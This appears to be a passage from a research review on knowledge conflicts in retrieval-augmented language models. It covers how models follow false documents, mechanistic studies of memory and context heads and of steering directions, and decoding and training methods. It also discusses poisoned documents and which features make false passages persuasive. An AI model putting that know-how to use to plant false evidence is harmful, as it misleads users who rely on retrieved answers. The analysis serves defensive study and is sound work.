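| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

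For every model except Llama, familiarity made little difference when the false sentence stood alone. It mattered much more once the model's own answer was part of the conversation, though Gemini still hardly resisted. (The preprint's discussion gives 94.6 per cent as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts in that setting, but its own results show that this is the rate for obscure ones.)

This is hard to reconcile with *ClashEval*, where models also had only one document as evidence and Claude Opus rejected most of the false ones. Jeripity Venkata didn't limit his questions to those the models could answer from memory, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2 per cent of the time when the prompt reminded it of a correct answer it had given earlier. Page visits are also a less direct measure than the model's own confidence, and they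 can't reveal an effect when nearly every answer follows the document.

A more likely explanation is how far the false claims were from the truth. *ClashEval* includes doses ten times too high and comical names, while Jeripity Venkata replaced each answer with a real one of the same type, such as another film director. Some of his replacements were accidentally absurd, and Llama rejected a sentence that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The studies also used different models and prompts, so they don't show whether newer models follow documents more readily.

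### How often the fact changes

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2, all with about seven billion parameters, accepted updates to changeable facts less readily than corrections to fixed ones, even though the updates are more plausible.

The researchers used the number of edits to a fact in Wikidata, a public database, to gauge how changeable it is. Their test has 2,500 static facts with no edits, 2,495 temporal facts with more than one edit, and 694 disputable facts, over which Wikipedia editors had repeatedly reversed each other's changes. For static and temporal facts, each model saw a Wikipedia passage once with the original answer and once with a similar but false one. The researchers called a model "persuaded" if it gave the passage's answer after having answered differently from memory. Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 were all persuaded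 more often on static facts than on temporal ones. The rates were 78.4 and 61.0 per cent for Llama 2, 70.5 and 51.6 per cent for Mistral, and 61.5 and 44.8 per cent for Qwen2.

Llama 2 repeated its remembered answer in only 6.2 per cent of static cases and 9.4 per cent of temporal ones, which explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from cases where it gave a third answer. The models also knew few of these facts beforehand, and Llama 2 answered only 13.1 per cent of the static questions correctly without a passage. The experiment therefore shows mostly how models take up new information, and less about how they keep to a correct memory.

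Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a changeable fact leaves several competing answers in the model's weights, making it harder for a passage to get the model to adopt a new one. The more often a fact had been edited, the less a passage tended to shift Llama 2's answers (a correlation of −0.27). This correlation was stronger than the one with popularity, but all their measures together explained about 14 per cent of the variation.

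Marjanović and colleagues found no link with uncertainty, which seems to contradict *ClashEval*, but the two studies measured different things. Marjanović and colleagues asked the model the same question ten times and measured how widely the meanings of its answers varied, a quantity called semantic entropy. High semantic entropy can mean that the model knows nothing or that it knows several rival answers, and a document might affect these two states differently. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues used the probability of a single answer and recorded whether the model then abandoned it.

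Jeripity Venkata found no effect of edits after he controlled for popularity. His test only weakly challenges the earlier result, because his questions mainly concerned films, books and other works whose creators don't change. He also counted edits to a subject's whole Wikidata entry, while Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact.

### How relevant and fluent the text is

A document has little influence on the answer unless it concerns the question. Du and colleagues found that statements that named the subject of the question were significantly more persuasive than statements that didn't. This held for 95 to 100 per cent of the kinds of open question, depending on the model. Confident wording mattered less. Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions, perhaps only because the word made "yes" a more likely continuation.

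Fluency had a more consistent effect in the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. When they replaced a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) elaborating on the same claim, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. This agrees with what Xie and colleagues found when comparing written passages with entity substitution, and extends it to much smaller models.

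Text written by a language model often has both qualities. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) paired a passage that a model had written for a question with a passage retrieved from Wikipedia. They kept only pairs in which one passage led the model to the correct answer and the other to a wrong one. GPT-4 answered 91.3 per cent of the Natural Questions items correctly when the model-written passage was the correct one, but only 17.7 per cent when the retrieved passage was. It had answered all of the latter items correctly when given the retrieved passage alone.

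Agreement with memory doesn't explain the preference for model-written passages. Tan and colleagues also examined cases in which a model-written passage, a retrieved passage and the model's memory each supported a different answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 chose the model-written passage's answer 67.8 per cent of the time, the retrieved passage's 12.9 per cent and the answer from memory 0.9 per cent.

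The researchers found two likely causes of the models' preference for model-written passages over retrieved ones. Model-written passages resembled the question more closely, often repeating its phrasing, and the larger this difference was, the stronger the preference. They were also complete, whereas retrieval systems commonly cut articles into pieces of fixed length. To test the effect of completeness, the researchers had the models write longer passages, then cut these to the length of the retrieved ones. On a scale from −1 (always the retrieved passage) to 1 (always the model-written one), GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.75 to 0.49 on Natural Questions when they cut at the end of a sentence. Cutting in mid-sentence made almost no further difference, so a complete explanation mattered more than a complete last sentence.

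Tan and colleagues always supplied two passages, so they measured which one a model follows, and their result doesn't show how often it would follow a model-written passage supplied alone. The result does suggest that a false passage written to answer a specific question could have an advantage over a true excerpt from a longer article.

These effects are harder to find in ordinary web text. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) paired real claims with evidence retrieved by a search. No single property of the text strongly predicted whether a model would use it. The type of website was more informative, and Augenstein, a co-author, reports that models made particular use of pages from fact-checkers. She attributes this to the pages' direct and assertive language, although the controlled test by Du and colleagues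 found a clear benefit from assertiveness only for yes-no questions. Several helpful features probably occur together on real pages, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

### How the prompt frames the choice

Instructions can outweigh all of these factors. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt asked it to use its own judgement than when the prompt told it to follow the text strictly. Jeripity Venkata found a much larger effect in five newer models on 100 of his questions. When he told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence practically every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, 7.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 50.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and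 70.8 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

Gemini had followed almost every false sentence in the other two settings, so its low rate here is evidence that the false sentences had evidently not erased its memory and that it could use that memory when instructed to. But such an instruction may offer less protection against a more plausible falsehood. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore a plausible false passage, it gave the right answer only about a third of the time.

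Small changes in the question can affect the answer as much as an explicit instruction. Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false capital and then asked for the capital in five ways. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when asked "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but gave it 95 per cent of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of Poland is". An irrelevant paragraph about plant cells, inserted between the false statement and the question, raised the rate of false answers in one Pythia model from 29 to 93 per cent, but lowered it by 38.8 percentage points in a Ministral-3 model. All the models received plain text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a finished product.

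## What happens inside the model when the two disagree

When a document contradicts a model's memory, the model computes a score for each answer and usually writes the one with the higher score. Researchers have traced where these scores come from by altering parts of open models and recording how the answers change.

### How a transformer scores the next word

Today's large language models are nearly all transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, and each layer then adds something to that vector. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the update as

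x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward block. An attention block contains several heads. Each head gives a weight to every token so far and copies a mixture of their information to the current position. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time and can store facts. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

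Recalling a fact takes both attention and MLP blocks. When a model names a country's capital, attention heads must first bring the country's name to the final position. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified two heads that do this. One could already turn some country names into capitals, and the other mostly amplified whichever answer scored highest.

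Because the layers add their outputs together, researchers can split a word's final score into contributions from different components. In a made-up example, the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland:

| Source of the score | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the stored fact | 3 | 0 |
| Copying from the prompt | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 |
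| Total | 4 | 5 |

If these were the only two candidates, softmax would give "London" a probability of 73 per cent. Without the false sentence, the copying row would be zero and "Warsaw" would have 95 per cent. Recall adds 3 to the score for "Warsaw" in both cases, so the model still retrieves the stored fact even when the document's answer scores higher.

### Heads that favour memory or the document

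In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for these contributions in Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 attention heads. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. On a sample of 200 prompts, they calculated how much each head added to the scores of the true and false capitals. They used the term "memory heads" for those that consistently favoured the true capital and "in-context heads" for those that favoured the false one.

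They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7. This goes further than switching the head off, because the head now counts against the answer it used to support. The model then gave the false capital 86.2 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent, and the true one 4 per cent of the time, down from 43 per cent.

Getting the model to favour its memory was much harder. Amplifying the same head raised the share of answers that gave the true capital only from 43 to 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, since the feed-forward blocks also store facts.

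The head also seems to be specialised for recalling places. Its weights mainly promote geographical words, and when the researchers made the same change on CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many subjects, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from the prompt, and more that matched neither. Reversing the head is therefore not a general way to make a model answer from its documents.

Jin and colleagues traced the process in more detail in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models, by blocking the final token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. The final token took in information from the question first and only later drew an answer from the sentence that contradicted the model's memory. Different words in that sentence supported each answer. When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris" even though the prompt gave Rome as the capital of France, blocking the final token's attention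 to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely. But blocking its attention to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less likely, because the name had been helping the model recall the true capital.

They also gave GPT-2 XL a true and a false sentence together. It chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6 per cent of the time, but it now copied that answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name. The confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues observed may work this way, with memory affecting which passage the model copies from. However, the true sentence came first in the template, so its position may have contributed to the result.

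To control the choice, Jin and colleagues developed a method of head pruning called PH3. It measures each head's effect in three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the false sentence and record the output of every head.
2. Run it again with the false answer replaced by a meaningless token, and record the outputs again.
3. Repeat the first run, but give one head its output from the second. The change in the gap between the two answers' probabilities is that head's effect.

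The researchers then pruned the most harmful heads by setting their output to zero. Averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, pruning context heads raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent. Pruning memory heads raised the share of answers drawn from the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. In Llama 2 7B, pruning worked slightly better than context-aware decoding, which adjusts word probabilities instead.

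Pruning worked in both directions, whereas Yu and colleagues' change to a single head had worked in only one direction. Jin and colleagues chose the heads using capital cities and describe them as universal, but their results on other subjects are mixed. When they asked GPT-2 XL which country something belongs to, pruning raised its use of memory only from 37.2 to 50.9 per cent. They acknowledge that the pruned heads may have other functions, and they didn't test what else the model loses.

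### Copying in a model trained for retrieval

The models in these experiments had no special training in using retrieved documents. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) instead studied ATLAS, a model trained together with its retriever. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a document, so it always had a correct memory to draw on.

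Their method, causal mediation analysis, tests which internal states carry an effect. For example, they replaced "Tehran" with "Rome" in a document about the capital of Iran and saved the model's internal states. They then ran the original document again with just one of the saved states inserted. They measured the result as

Y = log [ P(false answer) / P(true answer) ]

If inserting a state raises Y, that state helps carry the copied answer. Almost all of the effect came from states at the answer's position. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered more than attention, which seems to conflict with what Jin and colleagues found. However, ATLAS uses an encoder to read the text and a separate decoder to write the answer. Farahani and Johansson think the feed-forward blocks convert the copied word into a form the decoder can use, a step that GPT-2 doesn't need.

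In a second experiment, the researchers added noise to the words in the altered document that named the subject ("Iran") or the relation ("capital"). Noise in either affected whether the model copied the false answer, to nearly the same degree (a standardised difference of 0.07). The early layers processed these words, and the answer became important in later layers. They concluded that the model first checks whether a document is relevant and then copies from it.

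The check appears to be shallow. Farahani and Johansson list the answers ATLAS gave to "What is the capital of Sweden?" after different sentences:

| Claim in the sentence | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden made Stockholm its capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Sweden made Milan its capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan is a capital (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan is famous in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
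| Milan is famous (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Italy made Milan its capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

The sentence about Milan's fame in Sweden doesn't mention a capital, yet ATLAS's confidence in "Milan" was higher after that sentence than after the explicit falsehood. These are single examples, but they agree with Du and colleagues' finding that text is more persuasive when it names the subject of the question.

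Farahani and Johansson also report a large standardised difference (0.99) between questions where the model copied from the retrieved text and those where it answered from memory. This is weak evidence, because they sorted the questions by the model's answers and then compared how far those answers had shifted. They doubt whether their findings apply to ordinary language models, because ATLAS was trained on both good and bad documents and had to learn when to fall back on memory.

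### The same head can change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division into memory heads and context heads breaks down when the form of the conflict changes. They tested Gemma-2b on capital cities, first with one false sentence and then with a coherent paragraph that supports the same falsehood. For the single sentence, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer. They then removed the same heads when the model read the paragraph:

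| Head removed (layer, head) | Change in probability of the false answer, single sentence | Change, coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With the single sentence, all four heads made the false answer less likely. With the paragraph, two of them made it more likely. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", but a head that works against the document would be a memory head in Jin and colleagues' terms.) This is probably because each head works on the output of earlier layers. A longer passage changes that input, so the same weights can have the opposite effect.

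For the same reason, the effects of several changes don't simply add up. Li and colleagues ranked heads whose removal helped the remembered answer, then removed them in growing numbers while the model read the coherent paragraph. The probability of the remembered answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with the top-ranked head removed and to 0.24 with the top three removed, but fell back to 0.14 with the top ten removed. The made-up sum for "Warsaw" and "London" is accurate for one run of the model, but it can't be used to predict the effect of removing a row, because removing a component also changes what the later layers compute.

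Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE that uses only attention heads that help in every type of conflict. It selects these heads using as few as four examples. The model then runs twice. The first run stores the heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them, so that the correction doesn't depend on activations that the intervention has already disturbed. Li and colleagues report that JuICE could almost completely reverse the preference for a false paragraph.

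### A single direction for reliance on context

Other researchers have looked for a single place in the network that shows which source the model is choosing, whichever heads contribute to the choice. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, with seven to nine billion parameters, to follow or ignore a passage as instructed. The models reached 85 to 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers then ran prompts that differed only in this instruction and copied internal states from one run to the other to find where the difference arose.

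In each model, the researchers found a single direction in one layer that encoded which source the model would follow. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in a vector. By changing how strongly the vector at that layer contained the pattern, they could switch the model from one source to the other. The same direction also worked in versions of the model without the special training, even when the prompt contained no instruction about which source to use. This suggests that the training made use of something already present in the model.

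Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, obtained a similar direction without training the models at all. They averaged a model's internal vectors over questions asked alone, did the same for those questions with a contradicting passage, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then added a multiple of the difference, *v*, to the vector *h* at the end of a new prompt:

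h′ = h + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards its memory and a negative α towards the passage. On NQ-Swap, which uses the altered passages of Longpre and colleagues, they measured how often four models gave only the remembered answer or only the passage's answer:

| Model | Memory answers: unsteered | Memory answers: steered to memory | Passage answers: unsteered | Passage answers: steered to passage |
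|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

As a control, Lou and colleagues computed a direction from a random split of the examples, and it had almost no effect. The main effect is therefore real, but it is uneven and far from complete control. After one model read that George V Coast is in Africa, even the strongest push towards memory didn't bring back "Antarctica". They also ran the earlier methods on the same questions. Head pruning raised the share of answers from memory by 14.6 percentage points in Llama and 1.3 in Qwen3, compared with the average of 44 points that Jin and colleagues had reported for capital cities. The models differ, and Lou and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the gap suggests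 that capital cities make the problem look easier than it is.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Lou and colleagues argue that it represents a choice between competing sources, because directions computed from agreeing or irrelevant passages had weaker effects, but those effects were still large. On a set of coherent false passages, the main direction raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 15.9 to 86.5 per cent, and the direction computed from irrelevant text raised it to 74.0 per cent. Across four datasets, the irrelevant-text direction produced between about half and four-fifths of the main direction's gain. Much of the direction may therefore record only that a passage is present. A 2024 study by Cheng and others, cited by Jeripity Venkata, fits this reading. When any context preceded the question, even irrelevant context, models failed to use an answer stored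 in their memory in over 60 per cent of cases.

A single direction is compatible with heads that favor the document on some prompts and the model's memory on others. The direction lies in a vector that adds up the outputs of many components, so different heads could contribute to it on different prompts. This is an inference, because neither steering study traced which heads contribute.

Steering changes how much a model relies on a passage, whether or not the passage is true. Lou and colleagues tested it on RGB, a set of 100 questions with deliberately false passages, and counted how often the model gave the false answer. Llama's count rose from 62 to 82. The rise shows that the model used the passages more, and the study lists it among its improvements in retrieval tasks, even though the additional answers were false. In the World Cup example, steering towards the context would favour both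 the true match report and the poisoned page, while steering towards memory would give "Argentina" in both cases. Someone has to know which source is right to set α correctly, and a model could need a different setting for every question.

Steering can also cause errors when there is no conflict. On questions that a model had answered perfectly without a passage, steering it towards memory cut accuracy to between 80.8 and 98.0 per cent, depending on the dataset.

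### Where the preference comes from

A model learns both to recall facts and to copy from context because predicting its training text requires both. The next word may depend on a fact that appears nowhere nearby, or it may repeat a name from an earlier sentence. Li and colleagues analysed a simplified model mathematically and found that ordinary training on such a mixture pushes individual attention heads toward doing both. The conflict arises when a prompt calls for both at once and they lead to different words.

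How often a name appears in the training text affects which answer the model gives. Yu and colleagues counted names in the Pile, the 210 million documents used to train Pythia. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave its true capital instead of the false one it was shown. The model was also less likely to accept a false answer that appeared often, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Reversing the memory head removed these differences, which suggests that they arise partly through that head. But the model then gave the false answer 86 per cent of the time, which left little room for frequency to have an effect.

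Other properties of the text matter besides frequency. Jeripity Venkata describes a 2025 study by another Chen and colleagues on how repetition, inconsistency and uneven coverage in training data shape a model's preference between memory and context. The study found that models relied on memory for facts they held with high confidence and on the context for new ones.

Later training can shift the balance between memory and documents in either direction. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. Over six kinds of fact, the further training reduced Qwen3's reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points and increased that of Ministral-3 Instruct by 20.9. On the question of who wrote a book, reliance on memory fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 in the eight-billion-parameter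 Ministral. Because the comparison covers all of the further training, it can't identify which part caused the change. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found one possible cause when training on less relevant passages made their models rely more on memory.

### From small open models to large deployed ones

These interventions require access to a model's internal activations. Companies don't give outsiders that access to their commercial models, so the causal evidence comes from open models, mostly with fewer than ten billion parameters. Some of this evidence holds across model sizes and families. Lou and colleagues report similar steering effects in four larger open models. Fouilhé and colleagues decoded the leading answer at each layer of 31 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and found that the remembered and the false answers separated clearly only in the second half of the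 network. They didn't intervene on the activations, but their result agrees with what Jin and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL.

The balance between memory and context is much harder to extrapolate. Yu and colleagues found that larger models answered from memory more often, and so did Fouilhé and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. But the commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's tests nearly always followed a lone false sentence, although the trend suggests that the largest ones would rely on memory. He used other questions and prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The trend exists partly because small models often don't know the answer in the first place. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the books' authors, even without a false sentence.

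A commercial model probably has the same basic architecture, so it is reasonable to expect recall and copying to compete inside it too. But the experiments don't justify assuming that the same few heads or a single direction would control the outcome, or that the effects would be as large.

Many deployed models also write out their reasoning before they answer, whereas these experiments mostly examined short, direct answers. Every word a model writes becomes part of its context, so if it writes down a remembered fact while reasoning, it can then copy that fact, as GPT-2 XL copied the true capital when a sentence supplied it. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence less often when its own earlier answer was still in the conversation.

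## Faithfulness to the document and truth of the answer

A faithful answer agrees with the supplied documents, but it is true only if they are.

Models can rank in opposite orders on faithfulness to the document and truth of the answer. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built a test called ConFiQA from facts about popular Wikipedia subjects. In its simplest part, GPT-4 wrote a true description of each subject, the researchers replaced one fact with a false one, and eight models answered a question about that fact. Llama 2 7B, the most faithful of the eight, gave the passage's false answer 61.5 per cent of the time and the true answer 25.6 per cent, the lowest rate of true answers. GPT-4o, the least faithful, gave the false answer 12.1 per cent of the time and the true answer 56.7 per cent, the highest rate of true answers.

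The terms used in this research can hide the difference between faithfulness and truth. In one harder ConFiQA item, the passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question is who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen. A model that answers "Željko Komšić" is called "faithful", and one that answers "Charles III" is called "stubborn". *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "trustworthy" if it answers from the context and not from its memory. Such terms make sense only when the documents are reliable.

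A newer version of the faithfulness goal also covers documents that don't contain the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) rewards models during training for answering when the context is sufficient and for abstaining when it isn't. This discourages guessing, but a false passage that clearly answers the question would presumably count as sufficient.

### From usefulness to vulnerability

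The case that retrieval is vulnerable because it is useful has four steps:

1. People add retrieval to a model so that documents can correct and extend its memory.
2. Developers therefore train and prompt models to follow documents.
3. To the model, a poisoned document looks like a correction.
4. The readiness to follow documents that makes retrieval useful therefore also makes the system accept false ones.

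Retrieval does correct a model's memory, but it helps less when the model can already answer most questions without it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, tested GPT-4o with and without documents. A true document raised its accuracy from 39.0 to 84.7 per cent on questions from *ClashEval*, but only from 90.7 to 96.0 per cent on TriviaQA. A false document cut its TriviaQA accuracy to 23.3 per cent. If a system always follows its documents on questions like those in TriviaQA, false documents can lower its accuracy much more than true ones can raise it.

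A poisoned document can pass for a correction if its claim is plausible. A model can't use contradiction alone to detect poisoning, because every real correction also contradicts what the model learned in training.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions, giving them one document at a time. With helpful documents, their answers agreed with the medical ground truth much more often than with no document, while adversarial documents often eliminated almost all of that agreement. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did best with helpful documents but remained vulnerable to adversarial ones. Models that make good use of true documents aren't always equally vulnerable to false ones, though. In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus followed true documents about as often as GPT-4o did but resisted false ones better.

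The step about training and prompting is true of many methods built for retrieval, but less clearly of general assistant training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that removing safety data from the later stages of training made models less aligned but more faithful to supplied text overall. Faithfulness improved mainly on safety-related material and fell slightly on capability tasks. Ordinary training can therefore make a model less faithful to its documents, which is one reason researchers have developed methods to counter this effect.

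### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, began with a model that ignored a correction. LLaMA read that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that the country had won it twice. Their remedy, context-aware decoding, needs no training. For each new word, it runs the model with and without the document and combines the scores:

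adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with context − *a* × score without context

Softmax then turns the adjusted scores into probabilities. The number *a* sets the strength of the correction, and when *a* is zero the model behaves as usual. The method also has no effect if the document leaves the scores unchanged.

In a made-up example with only two possible answers and *a* = 0.5, the document supports a false answer:

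| | Score of true answer | Score of false answer | Probability of false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| With the document | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| Adjusted | 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0 | 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 3 | 95% |

The method subtracts part of the scores the model gives from memory, without the document. If the model had no preference without the document (a score of zero for both answers), the same scores with the document would give the false answer a probability of only 82 per cent. So if the scores with the document stay the same, a stronger memory of the true answer makes the method favour the false answer more.

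Shi and colleagues set *a* to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for conflicts. LLaMA 30B gave the false answer in Longpre and colleagues' altered passages 37.7 per cent of the time with the method, up from 9.6 per cent without it. With the original passages, its correct answers rose from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues count both changes as improvements because they intend the method for "reliable and trusted information". The largest FLAN-T5 model, which had already trained on these questions, became less accurate with both kinds of passage. It followed altered passages more often (77.1 per cent, up from 73.0) and answered correctly from original ones less often (82.5 per cent, down from 85.5).

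Making a model rely more on its documents doesn't make it interpret them more accurately, either. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) found that COIECD, another decoding method, reduced the type of error it handled best by 8.6 per cent on average but increased misinterpretations of the context by up to 12.8 per cent.

### Training on false documents

Training can make the preference for documents permanent. Zhang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program scores them. They replaced the answers in Natural Questions passages with false ones, as Longpre and colleagues had done, and scored each response as follows:

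- A reward if the response contained the false answer and not the true one.
- A penalty if it contained the true answer.
- A separate penalty if it contained neither.

Further penalties kept the model close to its original style and stopped it from repeating itself. The researchers then tested it on altered passages, using only questions that it could answer correctly without a document. After training, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the false answer 94.9 per cent of the time, up from 46.0 per cent, and its memorisation ratio fell from 40.0 to 0.7 per cent.

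The effect was less consistent on other data. Zhang and colleagues say that their method generalises well, but on the model-written passages of Xie and colleagues the same model followed the false evidence less often than before. On PopQA the rate fell from 74.1 to 66.1 per cent and on StrategyQA from 73.5 to 64.9. Vicuna 7B improved on StrategyQA, from 67.0 to 77.1 per cent. (The study prints identical PopQA figures for the two trained models, so one pair may be a copying error.)

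Context-DPO, the training method of Bi and colleagues, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, the model learns by reducing the loss

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

Here π₀ is an answer's probability under the original model, and π is its probability under the model being trained. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In Context-DPO, the preferred answer follows the altered passage, and the rejected answer is the true one.

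The table shows the results on ConFiQA questions with one altered fact:

| Model | False answers before | False answers after | True answers before | True answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 25.6% | 3.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 78.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 43.3% | 11.6% |

Bi and colleagues recommend such training as standard practice, partly because it barely changed the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But that test supplied no documents, so it shows only that the models could still answer from memory when nothing contradicted it. The table shows that they used this memory much less when a passage contradicted it. Neither test measured whether the models could still reject a false document when they should.

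Researchers have continued to use this approach. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) added ConFiQA to its own training data so that its model would "trust retrieved evidence". Each of these examples pairs a question with a passage that supports a false answer, just as a successful poisoning attack does. The training is meant to prepare the model for real corrections, but nothing in the training signal helps it distinguish corrections from attacks.

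### When following the document is the better rule

A made-up example shows why a developer might still choose to favour documents. Suppose a model's memory is right for 90 per cent of questions, its documents are right for 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. The cases in which exactly one source is right divide as follows:

- Only the document is right: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095
- Only memory is right: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

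The document is then right in 0.095 / 0.140, or about 68 per cent, of these conflicts, so the model should follow it.

Now suppose an attacker has targeted the question, and documents about it are right only half the time. Only the document is right with probability 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, and only memory is right with probability 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. Memory is right in 90 per cent of the conflicts, so the best policy is now to trust memory over the document. The prompt doesn't directly show which situation applies, because in both it contains a question and a relevant passage.

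A developer who needs one rule for both situations might choose the one with the higher average accuracy, but that rule can still fail seriously on the questions attackers target. If attackers target 1 per cent of questions, always following documents gives the right answer 94.55 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for relying on memory. Following documents remains more accurate on average until attackers target one question in nine. On the targeted questions, however, following documents is right only half the time, while memory is right nine times in ten.

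The example simplifies in two ways. The model's errors and the documents' errors may not be independent, because the model may have learned a mistake from the same web pages that the retriever finds. A model's memory is also more reliable on some questions than on others, so deciding question by question whether to trust the document could work better than a fixed rule.

### Whether a model can weigh the evidence

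Huang and colleagues argue that a model should adjust its trust to each case. They call this situated faithfulness and measure it as the average of a model's accuracy with true documents and its accuracy with false ones. One of their methods has the model answer once from memory and once from the document. It keeps the remembered answer if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold and otherwise uses the document's answer. The table compares this rule for GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt that tells the model to use the document:

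| Questions | No document | True document: ordinary prompt | True document: confidence rule | False document: ordinary prompt | False document: confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90.7% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 23.3% | 88.0% |
| FreshQA (partly time-sensitive) | 63.3% | 93.7% | 83.7% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| *ClashEval* | 39.0% | 84.7% | 61.6% | 24.7% | 40.6% |

On TriviaQA, the rule removed almost all the harm from false documents and lowered accuracy by three percentage points on true ones. This is strong evidence against the view that a useful system must accept whatever it retrieves. But the advantage shrinks as the model's memory gets worse. These figures imply that the rule improves average accuracy if more than about 4 per cent of documents are false on TriviaQA, about 18 per cent on FreshQA, and about 59 per cent on *ClashEval*.

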